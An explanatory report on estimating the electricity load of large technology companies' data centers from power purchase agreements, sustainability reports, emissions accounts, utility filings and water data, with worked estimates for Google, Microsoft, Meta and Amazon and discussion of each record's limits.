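# Power purchase agreements and corporate energy disclosures as evidence of data-center load

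## The records, and what each one measures

Data centers are buildings full of computer servers, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. The companies that run them seldom publish how many AI chips they own or where the chips are. Their electricity use is harder to hide, because a company that wants several hundred megawatts has to sign contracts for the power, often under a regulator's oversight, and usually reports its use to investors and the public afterwards. Analysts use these documents to estimate the size of a company's data centers and, less reliably, its computing capacity. These estimates might also help a government or an international body check whether the parties to an agreement limiting AI computing are complying.

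Electricity use is evidence of computing because a chip computes only while it draws current. The chip turns nearly all of that energy into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove the heat use more electricity. Anyone who runs many chips for long must therefore buy or generate power roughly in proportion. AI chips are expensive, so their owners try to keep them busy day and night. Orrick's *Powering Data Centers* (2025), a law firm's guide for developers, gives the industry's standard of availability as 99.999 percent, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. That standard covers how dependable the supply must be, not how steady the draw is, and the same guide mentions fast ramping at peak times. Treating a data center as a steady load is therefore safer when estimating a year's total than when estimating the load in a particular hour.

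### Power, energy and overhead

Power is a rate and energy is an amount. A site that draws one megawatt (MW) for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). Contracts mostly give power, and annual reports mostly give energy, either in MWh or in terawatt-hours (TWh), each of which is a million MWh. To get from a year's energy to the average load, divide by the 8,760 hours in the year:

1 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 1,000,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 114 MW

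One terawatt-hour a year is an average load of about 114 MW. The average does not show growth within the year. A site that opened on 1 July and drew 200 MW from then on would average only about 100 MW for the year.

Some of a data center's electricity goes to cooling and other overhead, and the rest goes to computing equipment, whose power draw analysts call the IT load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use. Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025), the tables behind the company's report on 2024, gives a PUE of 1.08. At that ratio, a site drawing 108 MW uses 100 MW for servers and network gear and 8 MW for overhead.

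Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water a data center uses per kilowatt-hour (0.001 MWh) of computing electricity. It is useful to estimators because water figures are sometimes available when electricity figures are not. Some companies count withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, while others count consumption, which is the part it does not discharge. Meta's data centers withdrew 4,145 million liters in 2024 and consumed 2,974 million, so counting consumption instead of withdrawal lowers their WUE by more than a quarter.

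Meta counts water withdrawal and reports a WUE of 0.19. Dividing its data-center withdrawal by the computing electricity implied by a PUE of 1.08 gives about 0.25, or about 0.235 without leased sites. The published ratio presumably covers a narrower set of sites or inputs. Using it to estimate Meta's electricity from its data-center withdrawal would give a figure about 30 percent too high.

### Power purchase agreements

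A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's output, or the financial equivalent, at an agreed price. According to Power Magazine, such contracts often run for 10 to 20 years and set the date when the plant starts commercial operation, the delivery schedule, penalties for delivering too little, and the terms of payment and termination. The contract is written for the buyer, the plant's owner, and lenders who want to see predictable revenue before they finance construction. Outsiders rarely see the text, but they get an announcement around the time of signing that typically includes the plant's capacity.

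That announcement may come years before the plant runs. Brandt, in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, wrote that Google signed for over 12 gigawatts (GW, a thousand MW) of clean energy in 2025, enough to supply a country the size of Greece "once operational". Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, reported that Meta had contracted more than 30 GW of clean energy and that less than half of it was generating. Adding up a company's PPAs therefore gives the capacity it wants, which can far exceed the electricity it uses.

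The capacity in a power purchase agreement announcement is the plant's maximum output. A plant's capacity factor is its actual annual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. A 100 MW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25 percent produces 219,000 MWh a year, as much as a steady 25 MW load uses in that time.

How the plant connects to the buyer matters as much as its size. *Physical PPA*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page, describes a physical PPA as a purchase of power together with its renewable energy certificates, the US version of the energy attribute certificates used in other countries. Each certificate is a tradable record that a stated source generated one MWh. If the plant is away from the customer's site, the grid carries the power, and EPA notes that the plant and customer must be in the same power market for delivery to work.

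A virtual PPA delivers no electricity to the buyer. As EPA (2018) explains, the plant sells into its local wholesale market, and the two parties then settle the difference between the market price and the price they agreed on. If they agreed on $40 per MWh and the market pays $30 in a given hour, the buyer sends the plant's owner $10 for each MWh; when the market pays $55, the owner sends the buyer $15. The buyer normally receives the certificates too, but EPA notes that it still has to buy its electricity separately, from whoever supplies its sites. A company can hold a virtual PPA with a wind farm in a region where it has no data center, so the plant's location is weak evidence about where the load is.

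With behind-the-meter supply, by contrast, the plant stands at or next to the data center and feeds it directly, without using the public grid. The plant's capacity still overstates the load. Orrick explains that sites without even a backup grid connection are rare because their developers have to build extra generation to have enough power at all times. Meta took more than 99 percent of its electricity from the grid in 2024, so behind-the-meter supply hardly mattered for it that year.

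### Sustainability reports

Most large technology companies publish an annual sustainability report for investors, customers and critics, covering a year that has already ended. It is usually the best of the four records for estimating load, because it can include metered electricity use. Meta lists its 2024 consumption by site, from 22,963 MWh at a Kansas City data center that appears for the first time to 1,728,291 MWh at Prineville, Oregon. It reports its leased data centers as a single total of 3.07 million MWh, which leaves 17 percent of its data-center electricity without a location.

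Outside accountants check some of the numbers. The review Meta (2025) published with its index covers 2024 emissions and is dated 27 August 2025. It offers "limited assurance", a less rigorous check than a financial audit.

The main weakness of company reports is that their data are old by the time they come out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had published their reports on 2025 by early July 2026, but Meta's sustainability home page, *Connecting to a better reality*, dates the company's report to 19 November 2026. That was more than 16 months after the middle of the year it covered. Harder reports that Meta's electricity use grew 35 percent in 2025. If growth continued at that pace, the load on publication day was about one and a half times the 2025 average that the report implied.

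### Emissions accounts

Companies that publish their electricity use usually publish their greenhouse gas emissions alongside it, on the same schedule and for the same past year. The main readers are investors and climate-target programs. Some companies publish fuller figures for emissions than for electricity, so an estimator has to understand how companies count emissions.

Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol), a set of standards from a partnership of businesses, governments and nongovernmental organizations. It sorts emissions into three scopes:

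- Scope 1 is what the company itself burns or leaks, such as gas for heating, fuel for shuttle buses, and refrigerant.
- Scope 2 is the emissions from generating the electricity, heating and cooling that the company buys.
- Scope 3 is everything else along its supply chain and in the use of its products, including the making of servers and the concrete in new buildings.

Electricity can move between these categories without any change in computing. In its accounts for 2023, Meta moved emissions from the overhead electricity at its leased data centers from Scope 3 to Scope 2. Its reported electricity use at leased data centers roughly doubled, from 1.11 million MWh in 2022 to 2.19 million MWh in 2023, and some of that increase may reflect the accounting change. The category for on-site gas power depends on who owns the plant. Power that a company buys from a neighboring plant owned by someone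 else typically counts under Scope 2, according to Orrick, but gas that the company burns in its own plant counts under Scope 1 and so does not appear as purchased electricity.

Most misreadings involve Scope 2, because it can be counted in two ways. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance*, in force since 2015, requires any company that operates in markets with electricity contracts or certificates to report both. The location-based method multiplies the electricity used at each site by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emissions rates attached to the company's contracts and certificates. A MWh covered by a wind farm's certificate counts as zero emissions, whatever plants were running near the data center at the time. Electricity without a contract or certificate gets the average emissions rate of all unclaimed power.

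An energy attribute certificate carries information about generation and no energy. To use one, the company "retires" it, so that no one else can make the same claim. Meta retires one for every MWh it uses, with this result:

| Meta | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 15,325,314 | 18,423,634 | +20% |
| Scope 2, location-based (tonnes) | 5,141,350 | 5,967,348 | +16% |
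| Scope 2, market-based (tonnes) | 1,658 | 1,358 | −18% |

Meta's location-based emissions figure for 2024 is about 4,400 times its market-based figure, though both are for the same electricity. The market-based figure fell in a year when consumption rose by a fifth. Its breakdown is also misleading, since Meta's offices accounted for 1,223 of the 1,358 tonnes but used 2 percent of the electricity. The market-based total is close to worthless as evidence of load because it measures how completely the company has covered its consumption with certificates, and Meta's coverage is nearly complete.

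The location-based figure does depend on consumption, but also on the emissions factor of the local grid. In 2024, Meta's data center in Luleå, Sweden, used 468,809 MWh and had location-based emissions of 5,298 tonnes. The one in New Albany, Ohio, used slightly more electricity, 521,217 MWh, but its emissions were 216,600 tonnes. To estimate electricity use from a company's emissions, an estimator has to know which grids its sites are on and divide by the emissions factor for each.

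Headline emissions totals are even less useful for measuring load, because they combine all three scopes. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) gives Meta's total footprint for 2025 as 11.9 million tonnes after contracts and credits, up 45 percent, and 21.7 million tonnes on a location basis. Much of the increase came from purchased goods and from capital goods such as servers. Meta's electricity use rose 35 percent, which Harder calls comparable to the other large technology companies, but their emissions rose by only 16 percent (Amazon), 18 percent (Google) and 25 percent (Microsoft). Ranking the four companies by emissions growth would therefore not rank them by load growth.

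A proposed rule change would make companies match certificates to their consumption by location and by hour, instead of over a whole year. That would tie the market-based figure much more closely to where and when a company uses power. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22 percent of respondents to a consultation, and 12 percent of businesses, strongly favored the proposal. GHG Protocol (2026) plans another consultation for the second quarter of 2027 and a final standard for the end of 2028, so reports for the next couple of years will probably look much like the present ones.

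### Utility contracts and filings

Most data centers get their electricity from the local utility, which in most US states is a regulated monopoly. Their contract sets how much power the site may draw and who pays for the new lines and plants it needs. Orrick describes many of these deals as one-off negotiations, though it expects more utilities to adopt standard terms, known as tariffs, for very large customers. Some tariffs are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for all or a set share of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses the power. A company that accepts these terms probably expects to need most of that capacity. But contracted capacity measures what the site could draw, and actual use may take years to approach it.

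Before construction, a utility must file with the state regulators who decide whether it may build and what it may charge. Harder reports that the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units in Louisiana, totaling more than 5,200 MW, to serve Meta's data centers. Filings like this give a place and a rough date, which sustainability reports omit for sites that have yet to open.

Companies that sell wholesale power at market rates must send quarterly summaries of their past sales to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A data center owner that only buys power does not need permission to sell at those rates, so it does not have to file these reports. The sellers' reports may not show the final customer either. In a "sleeved" deal, the plant sells to the utility and the utility resells to the data center, so the plant reports a sale to the utility.

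The table shows what each record measures. Emissions accounts have two rows because the two Scope 2 methods measure different things.

| Record | Who writes it, and when | Period it concerns | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA announcement | Buyer or plant owner, around signing | Future | How much generating capacity has the company agreed to pay for? |
| Sustainability report | The company, 6 to 11 months after the year ends | Past year | How much electricity did the company use? |
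| Location-based Scope 2 | The company, usually with the report | Past year | Roughly how much electricity did it use, if its grids are known? |
| Market-based Scope 2 | The company, usually with the report | Past year | How much of its electricity do low-carbon contracts and certificates cover? |
| Utility contract or filing | Utility and customer, before construction or connection | Future | How much power could a particular site draw, and from when? |

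## Turning a company's published electricity use into average power

Google, Microsoft and Meta each publish a yearly total for their electricity, so estimating their average load takes one division. (Amazon publishes no total.) The harder part is finding out what the total covers. An estimator can work in this order:

1. Find the electricity table. Companies often put it in a separate data appendix or attach it to the auditor's letter. Use the row for electricity in MWh, since rows for total energy also include gas and diesel.
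2. Read the footnotes. Companies use them to list sites they left out, quantities they estimated and methods they changed.
3. Fix the boundary. The total may cover owned data centers, leased data centers, offices or some mixture, and it may or may not include cooling at the leased sites.
4. Divide by 8,760. A leap year has 8,784 hours, but ignoring the extra day changes the answer by only 0.3 percent.
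5. Ask what the average hides. The load may have grown a lot during the year, its peak is higher than its average, and installed capacity is usually higher still.

### Google

Google's parent company, Alphabet, used 42,415,800 MWh of electricity in its data centers in 2025 and 1,170,800 MWh in its offices and other facilities. These figures are from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, a June 2026 letter on Alphabet's environmental data.

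42,415,800 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 4,842 MW

Google's data centers therefore averaged about 4.8 GW. Including offices would raise that figure by less than 3 percent, so for a company like Google it matters little whether the published total includes them.

When load grows during a year, the annual average understates the load at year-end. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports that Google's data centers used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of almost 39 percent. (The headline applies that percentage to the 43.6 TWh total, which includes offices.) Their average load was therefore about 3.5 GW in 2024 and 4.8 GW in 2025. If the load grew at a steady rate through 2025, it rose from about 4.1 GW at the start of January to 5.7 GW at the end of December. Actual growth is less even because buildings start up one at a time, but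 5.7 GW is still a better starting estimate for the end of 2025 than 4.8 GW.

At colocation data centers, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling for tenants' servers, Google counts the electricity its own servers use but leaves out cooling, lighting and other overhead. It reports the emissions from that overhead under Scope 3. The 42.4 million MWh therefore combines total site electricity at the data centers Google runs with IT load alone at the colocation sites. Dividing the whole figure by Google's PUE would subtract some overhead that was never included.

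The Scope 3 entry allows a rough estimate of the missing part. Google attributes 555,000 tonnes of emissions to overhead at colocation sites. Its location-based Scope 2 emissions average about 0.35 tonnes per MWh across the company. At that rate, 555,000 tonnes correspond to about 1.6 million MWh, or an average of 180 MW. The true amount is probably somewhat lower, since the 555,000 tonnes also include emissions from fuel supply and transmission losses.

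The same 1.6 million MWh of overhead gives a rough estimate of how much computing Google has in colocation sites. Assuming those sites have a PUE between 1.3 and 1.5, their IT equipment uses 3.2 to 5.3 million MWh. That is an average of roughly 360 to 610 MW, or around a tenth of Google's data-center load.

As for location, Google splits its electricity only among four world regions, with 74 percent in North America. Its site-by-site table covers water alone.

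### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026), the appendix to its environmental report, reports that the company used 37,026,353 MWh of electricity in fiscal year 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. Dividing by the year's 8,760 hours gives an average of about 4.2 GW. The total covers every facility that Microsoft controls, including leased data centers and offices, and Microsoft does not report the offices' share separately. If offices use 2 or 3 percent of the total, as they do at Google and Meta, the data centers averaged about 4.1 GW.

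Microsoft's electricity use rose 24 percent from the previous year. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reports that the company's market-based emissions from purchased electricity rose 945 percent, because it had stopped buying and counting short-term certificates from existing projects. An estimator relying on that figure would have greatly overestimated the growth in electricity use. Location-based emissions rose 21 percent.

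Microsoft also lists electricity by location, but only for data centers it owns. The 29 entries add up to 15,931,489 MWh, an average of 1.8 GW. That is 43 percent of the company's total, the same share that S&P Global (2026) reports. The other 57 percent, an average of 2.4 GW, has no published location. Leased data centers presumably use most of it, because offices use little and the owned locations that Microsoft omitted account for less than 1 percent of its owned data centers' use. S&P Global adds that leasing from outside providers is a growing part of Microsoft's strategy.

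Coverage varies widely between regions. The table below compares the location entries with Microsoft's regional totals, assuming that Microsoft counts Australia and New Zealand under Asia and Mexico under Latin America.

| Region | Total electricity, FY2025 (MWh) | With a published location (MWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20,901,408 | 11,683,793 | 56% |
| Europe, Middle East, Africa | 9,975,755 | 3,541,984 | 36% |
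| Asia | 5,487,634 | 699,350 | 13% |
| Latin America | 661,556 | 6,362 | 1% |

Microsoft's location entries for Asia add up to an average load of 80 MW, but its regional total works out to 626 MW. Microsoft lists no locations in the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India or Japan, so any data centers it uses in those countries must be leased, still in testing or too small to list.

The largest entry is Boydton, a small town in southern Virginia, with 3,113,847 MWh. Its average load of 355 MW is nearly a fifth of the table's total. Des Moines, Iowa, is next with 246 MW. Microsoft defines a location as a metropolitan area, which can be a regional cluster, so one entry may combine several campuses. The average also doesn't give the capacity. Boydton could draw about 510 MW if its average load were 70 percent of installed capacity, or about 420 MW if it were 85 percent. Both percentages are assumptions,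 and nothing in the table shows which is closer.

The table is most misleading about current load in Atlanta. It lists 11,718 MWh, an average of only 1.3 MW, but excludes Microsoft's large AI campus near the city, which came into use after the fiscal year ended. Even if a site opens just before the year ends, the annual average greatly understates its load. If Atlanta had used all 11,718 MWh in June 2025, the last month of the fiscal year, its average load that month would have been 16 MW, twelve times the annual average.

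Microsoft also leaves commissioning, the testing of a new building's equipment before it enters service, out of the location table. Test loads at a large AI site can be heavy, so a campus can draw a lot of power for a while without appearing in the table, at the stage when outsiders know least about it.

Some entries may be estimates rather than meter readings. Where Microsoft has no measured data, it multiplies the site's capacity in MW by a coefficient, and it does not mark which entries are estimates. Dividing one of these estimates by the 8,760 hours in a year only recovers Microsoft's assumption about how heavily the site runs. Google also estimates missing data, using floor area and factors that vary by type of office, so its estimates probably concern offices more than data centers.

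### Meta

Meta lists its electricity use by site for each year from 2020 to 2024, so readers can track each site's growth. Harder reported that Meta's electricity use grew 35 percent in 2025, which Clancy attributes to new data centers. Applying that growth to the 2024 total of 18,423,634 MWh gives about 24.9 million MWh for 2025. Meta's average load thus rose from 2.1 GW in 2024 to about 2.8 GW in 2025.

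The site figures through 2024, converted to average load in MW, look like this:

| Site | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton Springs, Georgia | – | 25 | 73 | 111 | 135 |
| Eagle Mountain, Utah | – | 26 | 58 | 90 | 127 |
| Huntsville, Alabama | – | 10 | 42 | 70 | 99 |
| DeKalb, Illinois | – | 0.5 | 2 | 16 | 43 |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | – | 0 | 0.7 | 13 | 41 |
| New Albany, Ohio | 31 | 58 | 80 | 91 | 60 |
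| All leased data centers | 91 | 110 | 126 | 250 | 350 |

New sites took years to fill. Stanton Springs, Eagle Mountain and Huntsville each added between 25 and 48 MW a year, and all three were still growing in 2024. DeKalb used 79 times as much electricity in 2024 as in 2021. A site's first published figure is therefore a nearly useless estimate of its eventual size. A better assumption is that a young site will keep adding tens of megawatts a year until its published use levels off. The published figures include little of the electricity used in construction, because Meta counts builders' use under Scope 3.

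Meta's reported electricity use at leased sites rose from 0.8 TWh in 2020 to 3.1 TWh in 2024, but a 2023 change in how the company accounts for overhead at those sites may explain part of the rise. If the 1.11 TWh reported for 2022 covered only servers, and the leased sites had a PUE of 1.4, the 2022 total with overhead would have been about 1.55 TWh. The accounting change would then explain roughly 40 percent of the reported increase from 2022 to 2023.

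Meta's document is inconsistent about where the overhead is counted. A footnote places it in Scope 2 from 2023 on, while the methodology pages still list it under Scope 3. The footnote is probably right, because the relevant Scope 3 category held only 24,950 tonnes of emissions in 2024 under the standard method, far too little for the overhead of sites that used 3 million MWh.

Meta's reporting threshold can also shift load between rows. Meta puts facilities that use less than 100,000 MWh a year (11 MW on average), except owned data centers in operation, in a group called "other data center-related facilities", which includes colocation sites. When a colocation site grows past the threshold, its existing load presumably moves to the leased row. In 2024 the "other" group fell by 225,000 MWh while leased use rose by 882,000 MWh, so such moves could explain up to a quarter of that year's increase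 in leased use.

Meta's New Albany site used 793,063 MWh in 2023 and 521,217 MWh in 2024, a fall of about a third, while every other listed site used more. Meta gives no reason. It could have removed old servers to refit buildings for AI hardware, or it could have moved part of the campus to another row of the table. Water withdrawal at New Albany rose by 19 percent, but water is a poor check on electricity use here, since withdrawal at Forest City, North Carolina, fell by 71 percent while electricity use rose. Without an explanation from Meta, the drop cannot count as evidence that computing at New Albany shrank.

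### Leased and rented computing

Two companies can report the same electricity use at a leased data center. Microsoft counts what it uses at the leased sites it controls, and the landlord may count the same MWh. To avoid double counting, an estimate of the whole industry's load has to add up either the tenants' totals or the landlords'. Adding only the tenants' would miss the overhead at Google's colocation sites, which Google excludes from its total.

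Rented cloud computing works differently, because the customer controls neither the building nor the servers. Computer Weekly quotes Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, saying that much of the company's new capacity will not come online until 2027 or later, and that Meta has been signing cloud deals to get capacity sooner. Meta reports electricity for operations it controls, so the electricity used under those deals should appear in the cloud providers' totals and not in Meta's. Meta's published electricity use will then understate the computing it can use, while Google's and Microsoft's totals include chips that their customers are using.

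### How old the figures are

Brandt announced Google's report on 30 June 2026, and Smith and Nakagawa (2026) released Microsoft's on 9 July in *Responsibly building the AI future*. Microsoft's data are six months older than Google's because its fiscal year 2025 ended in June 2025. This difference is easy to miss, and S&P Global, for example, describes the 37 million MWh as Microsoft's use "in 2025".

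The difference in reporting years is large enough to affect a comparison. Across all facilities, Google averaged about 4.98 GW and Microsoft 4.23 GW, a gap of 750 MW. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing by 24 percent a year, it averaged about 4.71 GW in calendar 2025, which reduces the gap to 270 MW.

The last column of the next table shows each average projected from the middle of the reporting year to the day of publication, assuming the latest growth rate continued.

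| Company | Year covered | Published | Average load | Latest growth | Load at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (data centers) | Calendar 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 4.8 GW | 38.5% | 6.7 GW |
| Microsoft (all facilities) | July 2024 to June 2025 | 9 July 2026 | 4.2 GW | 24% | 5.9 GW |
| Meta (all facilities) | Calendar 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 2.8 GW | 35% | 4.3 GW |

The last column is more reliable for companies whose growth has been steady. Microsoft's electricity use grew by 26, 33, 30, 27 and 24 percent in its last five fiscal years, so using one year's rate to predict the next would never have missed by more than 7 percentage points. Meta's growth ranged from 20 to 35 percent between 2021 and 2025, and the same method would have missed by 9 to 15 points every time. A range is therefore better for Meta. If its growth was between 20 and 35 percent, its load on publication day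 was between 3.7 and 4.3 GW.

Companies also revise earlier years. Microsoft adds an acquired company to its data in the year after the deal closes, and adjusts past figures when a correction or change in method is significant. In the latest edition, it recalculated its water figures for every earlier year, partly because it had found volumes it had never reported. A growth rate should therefore use two years from the same edition, because taking the older year from an older report risks counting a revision as growth.

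### What the auditors checked

All three companies hire an accounting firm to give limited assurance on some of their data. In its review for Microsoft, Deloitte questioned staff and ran analytical checks. For a selection of the figures, it also tested the arithmetic, compared them with underlying records or watched how Microsoft collected the data. It concluded that it was "not aware of any material modifications" that the figures needed, which is a weaker statement than saying they are right. Neither Deloitte nor Ernst & Young, which reviewed Alphabet's data, lists inspecting data centers among its procedures.

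Deloitte reviewed only the first part of Microsoft's document, which contains the total of 37,026,353 MWh. The breakdowns by region and location are in the second part. The review therefore covers the total behind the 4.2 GW company average, but not the figure behind the 355 MW for Boydton. Ernst & Young's review for Google covers both the data-center total and the regional split. For Meta, Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025) gives no conclusion on anything in the sustainability report beyond the schedules attached to the letter.

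Deloitte's latest review of Microsoft's figures covers only fiscal year 2025, and the firm gives no assurance on revisions to earlier years. If Microsoft has revised the earlier year's figure, a growth rate compares a reviewed number with one that no auditor has checked in its revised form. Deloitte also tests the figures against criteria that Microsoft's management selected, so it would not treat leaving out colocation overhead or commissioning power as an error if the criteria allow it.

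Simple checks catch some of the remaining mistakes. Regional figures should add up to the total, and Google's and Microsoft's do. Meta's table of water consumption lists 162 million liters for data centers and 2,406 million for offices in 2021. Meta gives the same two numbers for water-stressed areas and all other areas that year, so someone evidently copied them into the wrong rows. The fifteenfold jump in the data-center figure, to 2,511 million liters in 2022, is reason enough to distrust the 2021 entry.

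## Estimating electricity use that a company does not publish

Amazon does not publish its total annual electricity use, but it must know the figure to calculate the share it matches with renewable energy, which it reported as 100 percent for 2025. According to Ernst & Young's description of the calculation, Amazon divides its renewable energy by the electricity used in its data centers, warehouses, offices and stores, and takes most of the electricity data from meters and utility invoices.

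Estimators cannot work out Amazon's electricity use from its 100 percent renewable figure, because the company counts the renewable share of local grids toward that figure and does not publish how much this adds. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025* has a table of emissions going back to 2019 but no matching table for electricity. It attributes 131 TWh a year to the company's carbon-free projects, but that number appears to include unbuilt plants. News coverage can also mislead. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals it used more energy than New Zealand in 2025* compares emissions rather than energy use, with 80.9 million tonnes for Amazon and 77.8 million for New Zealand.

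That leaves indirect methods. Amazon publishes enough about water and emissions to estimate its electricity use from each, but the two estimates are far apart.

### From water

Amazon published the water withdrawal of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for the first time in June 2026, according to Trellis' *Behind Amazon's industry-leading water efficiency score*. Amazon also publishes a WUE of 0.12, which its *Water stewardship* page says is based on withdrawal. Dividing the withdrawal by the WUE should therefore give the electricity used by the computing equipment. Most accounts round the withdrawal to 2.5 billion gallons, but Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* (2026) gives 2.48 billion (9.39 billion liters).

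9.39 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh ≈ 78 billion kWh = 78 TWh

Multiplying the computing equipment's electricity use by Amazon's PUE of 1.14 gives about 89 TWh with overhead. Starting from 2.5 billion gallons of water gives 79 TWh for the equipment and 90 TWh with overhead. The average load would be 8.9 GW for the equipment and 10.2 GW with overhead, more than twice Google's.

Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* gives 9.4 billion liters as both the water withdrawn and the water returned by Amazon's replenishment projects. The two figures can't both describe the data centers alone, because Amazon also says it returned three gallons for every four it used. The withdrawal figure is probably right, since it matches the 2.48 billion gallons, and some of the returned water may belong to Amazon's other operations.

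Rounding matters most in the WUE. A published 0.12 can stand for anything from 0.115 to 0.125, which puts the IT load between 75 and 82 TWh. With rounding in the water and PUE figures included, the total is between 85 and 94 TWh. Amazon's claim that its WUE has improved by 52 percent since 2021, when it was 0.25, may not narrow the range. Amazon may have calculated that percentage from the rounded numbers, since 0.12 is exactly 52 percent below 0.25.

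An error of 5 percent would be tolerable, but Amazon's water withdrawal figure and its water usage effectiveness (WUE) cover different sites. The withdrawal figure is for "leased, owned, and shared" data centers. Day and Ma (2026) report in *Amazon Says Its Data Centers Use 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water* that the WUE leaves out colocation sites, which supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2024. AWS's *United Kingdom Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise limits its regional figures to data centers that AWS operates.

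So what the division actually gives is this:

IT electricity at the sites Amazon runs + (water used at colocation sites ÷ 0.12)

If colocation landlords use the same amount of water per kilowatt-hour as Amazon, the mismatch makes no difference. If they use more, the method overestimates IT load. The next table shows the results for different colocation WUE values, still assuming that colocation sites account for a fifth of Amazon's IT load.

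| Assumed WUE at colocation sites | Amazon's IT electricity | Average IT load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no water) | 98 TWh | 11.2 GW |
| 0.12 (same as Amazon's own sites) | 78 TWh | 8.9 GW |
| 0.27 (Microsoft's published WUE) | 63 TWh | 7.1 GW |
| 0.84 (Amazon's industry average) | 36 TWh | 4.1 GW |

The industry average of 0.84 liters per kilowatt-hour is itself an estimate. Amazon converted an academic figure of 0.56 liters consumed per kilowatt-hour to withdrawal by assuming that cooling systems discharge one liter for every three they take in. In the table, though, the choice of boundary changes the result far more than rounding does. If a fifth of the computing is in ordinary buildings, the result can fall by more than half.

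Tests on other companies suggest that the method tends to overestimate electricity use. For Meta, dividing data-center withdrawal by the published WUE gives a figure about 30 percent too high. For Microsoft, Trellis reports a withdrawal of about 2.7 billion gallons in 2024 and a WUE of 0.27 for fiscal year 2025, which imply 38 TWh of IT load. Microsoft's entire electricity use in fiscal year 2024, including cooling and offices, was about 30 TWh. The Microsoft calculation mixes two years, and its water total includes offices. It may also mix withdrawal with consumption, since Day and Ma note that Amazon's peers tend to leave discharged water out of their figures.

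The water method is even less reliable for a single region. AWS's *Australia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives Melbourne a WUE of 0.02 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2025, so dividing the 2025 water use by the 2024 ratio would overestimate the load threefold. In India and the Middle East, Amazon uses no water for cooling, so a data center there could double in size without changing the withdrawal much. In Northern Virginia, Amazon's largest region, water use fell 42 percent in a year while computing grew.

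The same data give a more useful estimate of growth. Amazon reports that withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell by 2 percent in 2025. Its WUE fell by 20 percent. If both figures cover roughly the same sites, then their IT electricity grew by about 22 percent:

0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.22

Because the two WUE figures are rounded, the true growth could be from 14 to 32 percent. This calculation does not use the colocation water, so it avoids the largest error in the 78 TWh estimate, but it also does not measure growth at colocation sites.

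### Checking the result against a count of capacity

The 8.9 GW average also looks too high compared with the capacity of Amazon's data centers. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) cites a count by 451 Research, its technology research arm, of more than 7.2 GW of self-built IT capacity in the first quarter of 2026. The average draw of a group of data centers cannot exceed its maximum draw. The discrepancy is larger than the difference between the two figures, because 8.9 GW is an average for 2025 and Amazon was adding capacity quickly, including more than 1.2 GW in the last quarter.

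Part of the gap must come from sites that Amazon did not build. Oladimeji (2026), in *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025*, puts AWS's owned data-center and office space at about 28.4 million square feet and its leased space at a similar amount. If the self-built sites averaged 70 percent of their 7.2 GW, or 5.0 GW, leased and colocation sites would have to account for the other 3.9 GW. If colocation made up a fifth of the 8.9 GW total, or 1.8 GW, leased buildings would account for the remaining 2.1 GW.

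That is possible, but colocation water could explain the gap just as well, and 451 Research may have missed some sites. The capacity count alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### From emissions

The emissions method estimates electricity use by dividing location-based Scope 2 emissions by a grid emission factor. Ideally, the calculation would use the factor for each site's own grid, but an outsider who has only a company-wide total must choose one average factor for all sites.

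Meta publishes both emissions and electricity, so it is possible to measure how much harm this does:

| Meta, 2024 | Factor used (tonnes per MWh) | Estimated MWh | Actual MWh | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0.35 (Google's average) | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | −7% |
| Whole company | 0.335 (Meta's own, 2023) | 17.8 million | 18.4 million | −3% |
| New Albany, Ohio | 0.324 (Meta's own, 2024) | 669,000 | 521,000 | +28% |
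| Luleå, Sweden | 0.324 (Meta's own, 2024) | 16,000 | 469,000 | −97% |

One average emission factor gives a tolerable estimate for a large company with sites on many grids, because the errors partly cancel. It can be useless for a single site such as Luleå, where the grid is so clean that the method misses nearly all of the data center's electricity use. A company-wide estimate would have the same problem if most of the company's load were on one unusual grid.

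Amazon's main emissions table gives only the market-based figure. The location-based one is in a footnote to the schedule that Ernst & Young reviewed: 21.82 million tonnes for 2025. The schedule names the sources of the factors, such as the EPA's tables for US grids, but not the average that results, and Amazon does not list its emissions by site. The estimator has to borrow a factor:

- At 0.35, Google's average, Amazon used about 62 TWh.
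- At 0.324, Meta's average, it used about 67 TWh.
- At 0.30, to allow for cleaner grids than either company's, it used about 73 TWh.

These totals cover all of Amazon, including its warehouses, shops and delivery-van chargers. The water method gave 89 TWh for the data centers alone. For that to be consistent with 21.82 million tonnes, Amazon's average emission factor would have to be below 0.245 tonnes per MWh, about three-quarters of Meta's, because the rest of the company also uses electricity.

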